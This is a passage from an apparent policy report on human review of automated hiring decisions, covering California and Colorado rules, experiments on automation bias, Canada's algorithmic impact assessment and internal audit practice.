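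The British Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. This puts into statute roughly what the EU guidance says. Britain regulates solely automated decisions more lightly than the EU, usually requiring safeguards rather than an exception.

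California's new privacy regulations, which apply from 1 January 2027, set out the test in more detail. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which in practice means deciding without human involvement. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. A business whose reviewers meet all three requirements falls outside these rules.

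Other businesses must let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it. Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for hiring tools that only assess ability to perform, if they work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate. An employer relying on this exception would need evidence such as the bias tests described earlier. The regulations also generally exempt firms with revenue below about $28 million, unless they handle the data of 100,000 or more people or households or earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing data. California has enacted a separate law on automated decisions, SB 947, signed in September 2026.

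### Colorado's presumption that a visible score matters

Colorado's SB 26-189 applies to far more tools because a person's involvement does not by itself exempt a tool. The test is whether the tool's output "materially influences" the decision, but an employer could always argue that its recruiter barely glanced at the score. The Colorado General Assembly therefore let the attorney general write presumptions and examples to clarify the phrase.

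The Colorado Department of Law, which the attorney general heads, published draft rules in August 2026 and asked the public how to define material influence in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). The draft offered two versions of the definition. According to the law firm Seyfarth, both presumed material influence if an output such as a score or ranking reached the decision-maker, or filtered what the decision-maker saw, and agreed with the final outcome. A recruiter who looks at a ranked list and hires from the top of it would trigger the presumption, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*.

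The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November. The adopted presumption appears to be broader, judging by the passages quoted in Staney's newsletter for recruiters (*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, 2026). It applies when a tool produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the employer reviews it "before or during the decision-making process". The outcome no longer seems to have to agree with the score, and an employer can now use disagreement between them as evidence in its favor.

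The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided. As Staney reports, this evidence can show that the decision-maker:

- independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the tool's output;
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- had the authority to carry out their own review;
- had the necessary expertise in the subject;
- made a decision that was not consistent with the output.

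In a hiring example from the rules, a manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each one's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. If the manager simply picks whoever the tool ranked first and considers no other evidence, the employer has no rebuttal.

Time records may therefore help or harm an employer. A recruiter who clears 200 applications in two hours spends an average of 36 seconds on each, and a log of that session would be poor evidence of independent analysis. Staney points out that employers bought these tools to make recruiters faster, and that few employers have recorded how a recruiter reached a decision. To use the rebuttal, an employer would need to start keeping such records before a dispute, including which documents the recruiter opened and the reasons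 for the decision.

The rate at which reviewers disagree with a tool can be misleading. In the routing example, a perfect reviewer would overturn 15% of the doubtful cases but only 2.5% of the confident ones, so a low rate may mean that the tool is usually right. A high rate may mean that reviewers are careless. Employers may also encourage a few token disagreements to have some on file. A better test would compare how often reviewers overturn decisions known to be wrong with how often they overturn sound ones.

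The presumption determines only whether the law covers the tool, not whether the employer discriminated. An employer that rebuts it does not have to notify applicants or offer a review under the law. The law also excludes tools used solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review. That exclusion is sensible for a program that puts CVs into a common format, but a summary that omits an applicant's best qualification can lead to rejection even if the tool gives no score.

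### Review after a rejection in Colorado

Once the law covers a tool, a rejected applicant can ask for "meaningful human review". The statute requires the reviewer to be trained and to have authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must also be someone who considers the relevant primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". In hiring, that evidence would include the CV and work samples. The reviewer must have enough information to understand the tool's intended use and limitations, the categories of data it takes in and the main factors behind its output.

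Staney gives these deadlines from the adopted rules:

| The employer must | Within |
|---|---|
| Tell a rejected applicant what part the tool played | 30 days of the decision |
| Answer a request for more information | 15 days |
| Confirm a request for human review | 10 days |
| Complete the review | 45 days |

An applicant who hears on day 30 and asks for a review the same day may wait until day 75 for the result. To limit the damage, the August draft in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* required the organisation to suspend the adverse outcome during the review where possible. That could work for a tenant facing the end of a lease, but it would be difficult for an employer that needs to fill a post.

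The August draft, which the department revised in October and again before adoption, also describes most fully how regulators think a review should work. Whenever feasible, the reviewer would be someone who did not make the original decision and does not report to the person who did. Senior managers could not influence the result, and the organisation would have to protect the reviewer from retaliation. No automated decision tool could assist in the review, and Staney finds the same ban in the adopted rules.

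Under the draft, the reviewer first works out what kind of review could change the outcome. In one example, a landlord's software recommends against renewing a lease because of recorded violations, but an investigation had cleared the tenant of some of them. Rerunning the software would not help, because the software would still lack that fact, so the reviewer has to read the tenant's evidence. In a second example, the tenant's data are correct and show a perfect record. The reviewer has reason to suspect the software, and must either have it corrected and rerun or make a new decision from the evidence.

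In a third, less reassuring example from the draft, a shop's software refuses a customer a credit card, and the reviewer confirms that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the limit. The draft treats this as sufficient, although the reviewer does not substantively examine the underlying evidence. That seems to conflict with the statute's requirement to consider primary evidence. Such a review would also miss the problem described above, in which a model works exactly as its makers intended but gives wrong results, with high confidence, for a group.

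The organisation would have to send the customer or applicant the decision, the type of review, the factors considered and reasons specific to the evidence. It would also keep a record of:

- the reviewer's identity, authority and training;
- the times of the review;
- the evidence available, including anything the person sent;
- the reviewer's access to information about the tool;
- whether the reviewer approved, modified or overrode the output, with a written justification.

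An outsider could use this record to check most of the statute's requirements, but would need to look at many reviews to tell whether the reviewer was accepting the output by default.

The statute grants the right to a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Under the August draft, whether a review is reasonable would depend on the harm to the person, whether it can be reversed, the value of looking at the evidence, the cost, and the organisation's size and supply of qualified reviewers. The organisation would have to prove that a review was unreasonable. The draft presumes that a review is reasonable for a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, such as housing. An applicant rejected along with 5,000 others for one job would have a weaker claim, although the cost of reviews depends on how many people ask. If 1% of the 5,000 asked and each review took 30 minutes,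 the employer would need 25 hours.

### Whether Colorado can enforce the rules

The law and the rules take effect on 1 January 2027, but a court order currently prevents the attorney general from enforcing them. Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued in April 2026 to overturn Colorado's earlier AI law on constitutional grounds, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. The attorney general agreed to a pause while the legislature rewrote the law. According to Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation*, he had already told the court that he did not intend to enforce the old law or any replacement until the rulemaking ended.

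The US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), dated 27 April, also covers any replacement enacted in the same legislative session, including SB 26-189. It gives xAI 28 days from the final adoption of the rules to ask for a preliminary injunction, an order blocking the law while the case continues. If the adoption on 19 November counts as final, the deadline is 17 December. On 3 December, Staney described the rules as adopted but not yet final, so the deadline could be later.

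The order delays enforcement and also bars the attorney general from investigating alleged violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) also reported that violations in that period would be protected from penalties and investigation. An employer that refuses a human review in early January may therefore never face action for it under this law, even if xAI loses, unless the court rules unusually quickly or changes the order.

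Enforcement may be selective once it begins. The attorney general's department says it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations come into compliance. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this statement does not bind the department and leaves the phrase undefined. The Chamber asked for at least 12 months between the final rules being published and the duties starting, and for a presumption no wider than the statute. Its complaint about vagueness is fair, and applicants have as much reason to share it, since a recruiter who routinely approves a ranked list in seconds may be committing neither an egregious nor an intentional violation.

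The pause does not affect discrimination law. Under SB 26-189, neither using an automated tool nor complying with the bill's notice and review duties is a defence to a discrimination claim.

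## What experiments show about human reviewers

In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), the researcher Kyra Wilson cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they reject no one without human review. Whether this review makes hiring fairer depends on how reviewers use the tool's output. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021) uses a mathematical model to argue that nobody can judge the fairness of the final decisions from the predictions alone. Reviewers may override a fair tool only when it favours people they dislike, or they may catch an unfair tool's mistakes.

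### Hits, false alarms and the readiness to object

Signal detection theory, first developed for radar, gives a way to measure a reviewer's performance. A reviewer scores a hit by objecting to a wrong output and a false alarm by objecting to a sound one. Someone who objects to everything gets every hit, so the hit rate means little without the false alarm rate. The theory combines the two rates into separate measures of ability and of readiness to object:

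d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here H is the hit rate, F is the false alarm rate, and z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1). A higher d′ means that the reviewer is better at telling wrong outputs from sound ones, and zero means guessing. A higher c means that the reviewer is more reluctant to object. The first two reviewers below have the rates assumed in the earlier routing example:

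| Reviewer | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three minutes per case | 60% | 3% | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| 90 seconds per case | 40% | 5% | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Three minutes, readier to object | 78% | 9% | 2.1 | 0.3 |

The hurried reviewer has become worse at the job. The third reviewer is as skilled as the first but objects more often, which is an improvement only if wrong outputs are common or missing them does serious harm.

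In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,784 people online to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Half the participants only had to mark wrong figures, while the others also had to correct them.

Having to enter corrections made people object less. They let more wrong figures through, the result the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) highlights, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for people without this requirement, although a fuller statistical analysis found no difference in accuracy. The requirement seems to have made people more reluctant to object without making them worse at spotting errors.

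Participants' success depended heavily on the kind of error. They caught 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong part of the table, but just 31% of errors they could recognise only by applying the reporting rules. Similarly, a recruiter might notice that a tool had misread a graduation date but miss that it had undervalued a foreign qualification.

People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they raised more false alarms. The researchers measured attitudes for only 1,230 of the participants.

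### What counts as automation bias

Automation bias, or trusting a machine's output too much, leads to two kinds of mistake. A reviewer may overlook a problem because the machine raised no alert, or follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. Agreeing with a machine is not in itself automation bias, because the machine may be right.

Medical researchers use a stricter measure. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), participants assessed 20 tissue slides alone and then again with an AI's estimate. The researchers counted a case as automation bias only if the person's first answer was right, the AI's was wrong, and the person's second answer was wrong too. They divided the number of these cases by the total number of AI-assisted answers, so two cases in 20 answers would give a rate of 10%. *Stuck on Suggestions*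 (2026) counts automation bias similarly.

This method needs a right answer, which hiring decisions rarely have. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a reviewer who is meant to protect applicants' rights has to apply discrimination law, which depends heavily on context. The reviewer is not bound by the provider's fairness metric, so it is hard to show that the software unduly influenced a particular decision. Hiring experiments avoid this problem by giving people similar candidates with different advice and comparing the overall results.

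### What people do with biased advice

Early evidence on fairness came from criminal justice, in experiments on pretrial risk scores that Ben Green and Yiling Chen published in 2019. Participants struggled to judge how accurate the scores were. Seeing the scores could improve their predictions, but when participants departed from them, they were usually wrong to do so. Participants also showed racial bias in how they used the scores. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) draws on these results.

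In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) studied the same question in hiring. They gave 528 people in the United States, recruited online, four minutes to pick three of five candidates for interview. Four candidates had similarly strong CVs. Names and club memberships indicated that two of these were white men and that the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any answer that included him. Every remaining answer therefore included two candidates from one group and one from the other.

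Each participant did this four times, first without AI and then with advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers simulated the advice, basing the moderate bias on how often three real language models preferred white candidates. After they had also removed trials with a faulty mix of recommendations, 1,526 remained. The table gives the results for high-status jobs, with impact ratios calculated from the third column:

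| AI advice | Recommendations favouring white men | Answers with two white men | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | 0.99 |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% | 0.98 |
| Moderately favours white men | 73.7% | 75.0% | 0.71 |
| Recommends only white men | 100% | 90.4% | 0.58 |
| Moderately favours the other group | 26.3% | 25.0% | 0.71 |
| Recommends only the other group | 0% | 9.3% | 0.57 |

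Without AI, participants treated the groups almost equally. With moderately biased advice, they reproduced the bias almost exactly, and their choices would fail the four-fifths rule. They reduced the bias only when the advice was most extreme, and then only slightly. Even participants who called the advice poor followed it. When the AI recommended no white men for high-status jobs, these participants were about 45 percentage points less likely to choose two white men than without AI.

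The advice was easy to follow in this experiment because the candidates were equally good and participants had to reject one. They could use the AI's recommendation as a tie-breaker without lowering the quality of the shortlist. The results are strong evidence that biased advice can bias a shortlist, but they don't show that people would reject a clearly better candidate because of it. Most participants had little hiring experience, though experience made no clear difference within the sample.

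The European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). First, 528 members of the public added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. These people became the job and loan applicants. Each professional then chose between applicants in 12 pairs and earned money according to how well one of the chosen applicants had done.

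The researchers assigned 460 professionals to work without AI, 474 to use a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 to use a "generic" AI that took both into account and strongly favoured men. They told both AI groups which kind they had and warned that relying on the generic one could lead to discrimination.

The professionals mostly ignored the advice. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They would usually have earned more by always following the AI's advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

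The advice only slightly influenced each decision, but it still changed who got selected overall. Professionals working alone somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI, this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

The warning does not seem to have worked, since people followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Their own preferences also influenced their choices, about as much with either AI as without one.

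In both experiments, people reached less fair results with biased advice than they did alone. The professionals resisted individual recommendations far more than the American participants did, but expertise may not be the reason, since the professionals also saw pairs of applicants who visibly differed and had money at stake.

### Experts doing their own work

In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) compared studies that disagreed about automation bias. Nine had found it and four had not. Five of the studies that found it used workers from Amazon's online task marketplace, who had no stake in the task and were paid to finish quickly. Another two used experts, but gave them work unlike their own. Where experts had done something close to their real job, three studies found much weaker automation bias, and the four remaining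 studies found none. (These groups add up to ten positive studies, not nine, so the counts are approximate.)

The pattern makes sense, because a doctor has the knowledge to check a machine's answer and a reason to do so. But it comes from comparing a few very different studies, and many of those that found automation bias also used harder tasks, such as predicting whether someone would reoffend. Recruiters may also be prone to automation bias. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites research in which even experienced recruiters who were sceptical of AI tended to accept inconsistent recommendations.

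Evidence from real workplaces is mixed too. Green cites research on London police, who believed matches from a live facial recognition system were correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges, by contrast, often overrule risk scores, mostly to detain people the software recommended releasing. Several studies found that judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

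In the most encouraging case, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate, and an evaluation found that they overrode many of the tool's errors. The evaluation observed staff at work, without a randomly assigned comparison group, so it cannot show which features of the job led them to override those errors.

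### An explanation that seemed to reduce bias

Telling reviewers that a tool is biased might help if they can't see it themselves. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested a chart that showed how biased an AI was, in which direction, and which facts about the person contributed. They asked 48 Americans with no legal expertise to grant or deny parole to invented candidates. Each participant made decisions alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus the chart. The advice was right half the time, and a random-number generator produced the charts' bias figures.

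For each participant, the researchers measured the gap between the denial rates for Black and white candidates, ignoring which was higher. The average gap fell from 27 points without AI to 14 with the chart, and the researchers concluded that the explanations had made people fairer.

But participants made eight decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart, and small samples produce large gaps by chance. Suppose someone with no racial bias decides by tossing a coin. With n Black and n white candidates, the expected gap is:

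C(2n, n) / 4ⁿ

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from 2n. For four candidates in each group, this is 70/256, or 27%.

| Condition | Decisions | Gap reported | Gap expected from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 27.1 points | 27.3 points |
| AI advice | 16 | 18.8 points | 19.6 points |
| AI advice and chart | 32 | 14.4 points | 14.0 points |

The extra decisions could therefore explain the whole improvement. This does not prove that nobody was biased, because participants were not deciding at random, and chance produces smaller gaps where people mostly agree on a case. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged that the unequal numbers of decisions would not matter, but the match in the table makes that hard to accept. Giving each condition the same number of decisions would settle the question.

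The other results give little evidence that the chart helps. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. Participants agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without the chart and 56.6% with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. They also found the system with the chart harder to use.

### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

Green examined 41 laws and policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 stressed that staff could use their discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement. His argument against these policies runs as follows:

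1. Governments treat human oversight as a safeguard that makes it acceptable to use a controversial algorithm.
2. The safeguard works only if people can catch the algorithm's errors and biases.
3. Most evidence suggests that they cannot do this reliably.
4. Oversight rules therefore give false reassurance, and agencies adopt algorithms that they should have rejected.
5. When an algorithm causes harm, the blame falls on the worker who had the final say, while the vendor and the agency escape it.

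Good evidence supports the claim that officials rely on oversight in this way. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed risk scores in sentencing on the understanding that judges could decide how much weight to give them. The company behind the COMPAS reoffending score acknowledged that the software could be wrong and told staff to override it when appropriate.

The claim that reviewers fail is more open to dispute. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argues that oversight can work, citing British child-welfare experts who corrected bad algorithmic advice, but acknowledges that it often fails. In its authors' own experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice. Much of the other experimental evidence comes from laypeople, so "cannot" is too strong for experts doing familiar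 work.

Oversight may also serve purposes other than catching errors. *Better together* links human oversight to fairness in the sense of accountability and empathy. A person can listen to a rejected applicant and answer for the decision, which has some value even if accuracy stays the same, though it is little comfort to someone the reviewer wrongly rejects.

The claim that oversight rules cause agencies to adopt bad algorithms is harder to establish, because it requires evidence that the agencies would otherwise have rejected them. An agency short of money might have bought the software anyway. Whether blame shifts to staff depends partly on the law. Colorado's new law, for instance, gives the organisation, not the individual recruiter, the duty to provide a proper review.

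Green also objected that none of the documents defined "meaningful" oversight. California and Colorado have since defined it, requiring reviewers to have authority, understand the tool and consider other evidence. But Green had already argued that such conditions either do not improve decisions or are extremely difficult to meet.

Green would keep human oversight, but he proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision, give evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval. In Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, Wilson and her colleagues take a similar view of current rules, arguing that calls for a human in the loop do not address the influence of biased advice. I find Green's demand for evidence the most persuasive part of his case, because even if reviewers sometimes do well, an employer that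 relies on a reviewer to catch bias ought to know how often that reviewer catches it.

### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | Evidence | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Weak: a bias exercise may have changed some choices | Online, with the public |
| Deciding before seeing the output | Promising: better use of AI and more accurate decisions in several studies | Studies that include experts on realistic tasks |
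| Explanations | Mixed, with little sign that they reduce bias | Online and in laboratories, with the public and professionals |
| Seeded test cases | No direct test; early exposure to errors had no effect | Online, with the public |
| More time | Mixed: linked to more errors caught and more false alarms | Online, with the public |
| Authority to overrule | Necessary, but not enough | Interviews with professionals; observation of judges |

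None of this evidence comes from a trial of a remedy in a real workplace, except perhaps for some studies in Ziadeh and Knoche's review.

Wilson and colleagues had some participants take an implicit association test before choosing candidates and the others take it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status, and some employers use it in bias training. According to the study's summary, taking it beforehand appeared to raise the selection of Black and Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The exercise also takes only five minutes, so the result is poor evidence of how well proper training on a tool's known faults would work.

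Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely more on AI when they see its recommendation before forming their own view. When they form a view first, they use the advice more appropriately and decide more accurately. This is the best-supported remedy here, but it loses some of the time that employers bought the tool to save. A recruiter can still change a sound judgement after seeing the score, so the system should record the recruiter's judgement both before and after.

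A related approach is for the AI to give no answer when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians and found that it reduced the harm from wrong advice overall but led clinicians to miss more conditions (false negatives). In hiring, the equivalent mistake would be passing over a qualified applicant.

**Explanations.** Every professional who used AI in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, including gender where the AI used it. They still selected fewer women when they used the generic AI. An explanation is even less likely to help if it leaves out the real reason, as the language models' written explanations did in the earlier tests with changed names.

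In Beck and colleagues' statistical analysis, participants who spent longer were more accurate and missed fewer errors, but raised more false alarms. Participants chose how long to spend, so more careful people may simply have worked more slowly. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no difference, perhaps because it was only 75 pence.

Having very little time for each item can also discourage reviewers. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or on mistakes the AI was likely to make.

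American judges already have full authority to overrule risk scores, so authority alone does not make decisions fairer. Reviewers may also be reluctant to use it. In follow-up interviews, professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

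**Seeded test cases.** An employer could provide some of that feedback by mixing invented applications with known answers into a reviewer's normal work. In the closest experiment, Beck and colleagues made the first three figures wrong for half their participants, who did no better on the next seven than people whose first three were right. This gives no reason to expect that seeded cases will make reviewers more alert, but the participants never learned which answers they had got wrong.

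Seeded cases are still useful for measurement. Suppose a recruiter reviews 50 wrong outputs and 50 sound ones over several months, and objects to 30 of the wrong ones and two of the sound ones. The hit rate is 60% and the false alarm rate is 4%, but with only 50 wrong outputs, the true hit rate could plausibly be from 46% to 74%. Combining several recruiters' results would narrow that range.

The employer can also test reviewers for bias by giving different recruiters the same wrongly rejected application under different names. If recruiters reverse the rejection more often under a white-sounding name than under a Black-sounding one, the human review is itself adding discrimination.

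## Assigning responsibility: impact assessments, release reviews and outside audits

An analyst who finds bias in a hiring tool usually lacks the authority to suspend it, and the manager who has that authority may never see the test results. Organisations use impact assessments, release reviews and audits to get the results to someone who can act on them, and to record what that person decided.

### Canada's impact assessment

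An impact assessment is a structured estimate of whom a system could harm and how badly, made before the system goes into use. Canadian federal departments must complete one for any automated system that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. Questions about data and the decision's effects account for 107 of the 169 risk points.

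A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points gets 15% off its risk score. With R for the risk points and M for the mitigation points:

score = R / 169, if M is below 61.6

score = 0.85 × R / 169, if M is 61.6 or more

A score of up to 25% puts the system at level 1 (little or no impact), up to 50% at level 2, up to 75% at level 3, and anything higher at level 4. Each level triggers duties under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. In the 2023 version, these included:

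| Duty | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Public notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Same as level 3 |
| Final decision | Software may decide | Software may decide | A person must decide | A person must decide |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
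| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen transparency, testing and senior officials' accountability, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

Near the boundary between two levels, the discount can let a single mitigation point remove two of the strongest controls. Suppose a benefits system has 90 risk points, or 53%, which is level 3. It stays there with 61 mitigation points, but a 62nd cuts its score to 45% and drops it to level 2, where the software may make the final decision and the head of the department need not approve the system.

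The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, but for risk questions, not knowing the answer lowers the risk score.

Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and publish the final version. Experts check the answers only for systems scored at level 2 or above, so a department that wrongly scores its system at level 1 avoids the review most likely to catch the mistake. One published assessment, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps prioritise benefit claims, records 30 risk points on an older version of the tool. That score put the system at level 1, with no expert review and no notice to claimants.

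Publishing impact assessments gives outsiders a chance to object. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, interviewed a Canadian immigration lawyer who reads them to understand systems that affect his clients.

### Reviews that can stop a launch

A release review is a decision point before a system goes live, at which someone examines the evidence and can refuse permission. For systems at level 2 and above, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* sets out this sequence:

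1. The department finds reviewers, preferably from outside its own staff, with at least five years' relevant experience or an equivalent mix of education and work. They declare any conflicts of interest, including payment for the review.
2. The reviewers check the impact assessment against the project's documents. If they find discrepancies that call for a new assessment, they go no further until the department has dealt with them.
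3. They examine matters such as data quality, fairness, privacy and security, and divide the problems into major and minor. Major problems often require substantial changes before launch.
4. The project lead writes a response, which may reject a recommendation if it gives reasons.
5. The assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme considers the report and the response before the launch.
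6. The department publishes the report, or a plain-language summary if it has grounds for withholding the full text.

The guide suggests allowing one to three months. The reviewers can only advise, and at level 2 the official who weighs their objections also runs the programme that wants the system. At levels 3 and 4 someone more senior must also agree. Proposals for the 2025 amendment, in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, would have required the assistant deputy minister to approve a summary of how the system is fair and effective, and submit it before launch. Requiring a signature makes it harder to claim later that nobody knew about a problem, though it does not improve anyone's judgement.

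### An internal audit from start to finish

A review just before launch may find a problem that would have been cheap to fix six months earlier. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, proposed an internal audit that runs alongside development. They borrowed much of it from industries such as aerospace and medical devices, where companies have long had to show how they made safety decisions. For a hiring tool, its five stages might work like this:

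1. **Scoping.** The auditors compare the planned use with the company's stated principles and ask who could be harmed. They may conclude that the company should not build the tool.
2. **Mapping.** They interview the people involved and work out who chose the training data, the label and the cut-off. They also start a list of ways the tool could fail.
3. **Artifact collection.** They gather the datasheet, the model card and other records against a checklist. A missing document is itself a finding.
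4. **Testing.** They run their own tests, including attempts to make the tool fail, and rank the failures by likelihood and severity. Misreading an unusual file format may be common but easy to put right, while a hidden penalty for career breaks may cost people jobs without anyone noticing.
5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the principles from the first stage, and the company agrees a plan to reduce the risks or abandons the launch.

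Each stage produces documents that together make up the audit report. Internal auditors can see training data and unfinished models that a company would rarely show outsiders, and they can raise a problem while engineers still have time to fix it. But they work for the company they audit, which can keep their report private. Raji and colleagues presented internal audits as one check among several. They illustrated the method with hypothetical products, so their paper does not show that such audits change what companies release.

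### What ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST leave open

Companies often cite one of two general frameworks as evidence that they manage AI responsibly. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, assigned roles, risk assessments and internal audits. An outside body can certify that the organisation meets these requirements.

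*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) explains that the certificate covers the organisation's processes, not what a particular product must do. A vendor that followed its own procedures could hold the certificate and still sell a hiring tool with an impact ratio of 0.6. The EU has not adopted the standard as a way of showing compliance with the AI Act, whose requirements apply to each system.

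Jarvers was the AI governance officer at a certified start-up with about ten people in development and related roles. He and Papakyriakopoulos turned the Act's text into 14 requirements and held a workshop where the developers compared these with their daily work. The developers favoured requirements that helped users or made their own work easier, and saw those meant for verification as box-ticking. The study covers one small company and was co-written by one of its managers, but few studies look inside a development team. It also suggests a problem for audits, because developers least want to keep the records that auditors need.

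The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary guidance, and NIST does not certify anyone against it. It groups its recommendations under four functions:

- govern: assign responsibility and set policies;
- map: establish the system's purpose, setting and possible harms;
- measure: test for those harms, including unfair bias;
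- manage: decide what to do about the results, including whether to go ahead at all.

The framework recommends that organisations decide whether to proceed, but leaves each one to decide how much risk it will accept. *Moving Beyond Principles* (Burtscher and Dolata, 2026) offers more detail on fairness, with a table of practices drawn from 60 published sources and arranged by role and by how binding they are. A company would still have to assign specific people to the roles.

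### A ratio of 0.76 a week before launch

Suppose an employer plans to start using a hiring tool next Monday. Its written policy says that the tool may not launch with an impact ratio below 0.8 unless someone with authority signs a justification. The final test, on 900 past applications, gives these results:

| | Men recommended | Women recommended |
|---|---|---|
| With a career break | 5 of 50 (10%) | 12 of 120 (10%) |
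| Without a career break | 245 of 450 (54%) | 140 of 280 (50%) |
| All applicants | 250 of 500 (50%) | 152 of 400 (38%) |

The impact ratio for women is 0.76, and chance is an unlikely explanation (z = −3.6). The head of recruitment owns the test and could switch the tool off after launch. Before launch, it is safer to give the final decision to someone outside the recruitment department who has no deadline to meet, here called the release reviewer. The week might go like this:

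| Day | What people do | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | The analyst tells the head of recruitment, the release reviewer and the company's lawyer. | Tool version, data, counts, the 0.8 threshold, and who received the result and when |
| Tuesday | A second analyst repeats the calculation and looks for a cause. | Whether the figures match, and the results for people with career breaks |
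| Wednesday | The head of recruitment asks the vendor for a correction. The vendor needs three weeks. | The request and the reply |
| Thursday | The release reviewer hears the arguments and decides. | The options, the decision, the reasons and any objections |
| Friday | The head of recruitment tells staff what will happen on Monday. | The conditions for launch and the date of the next test |

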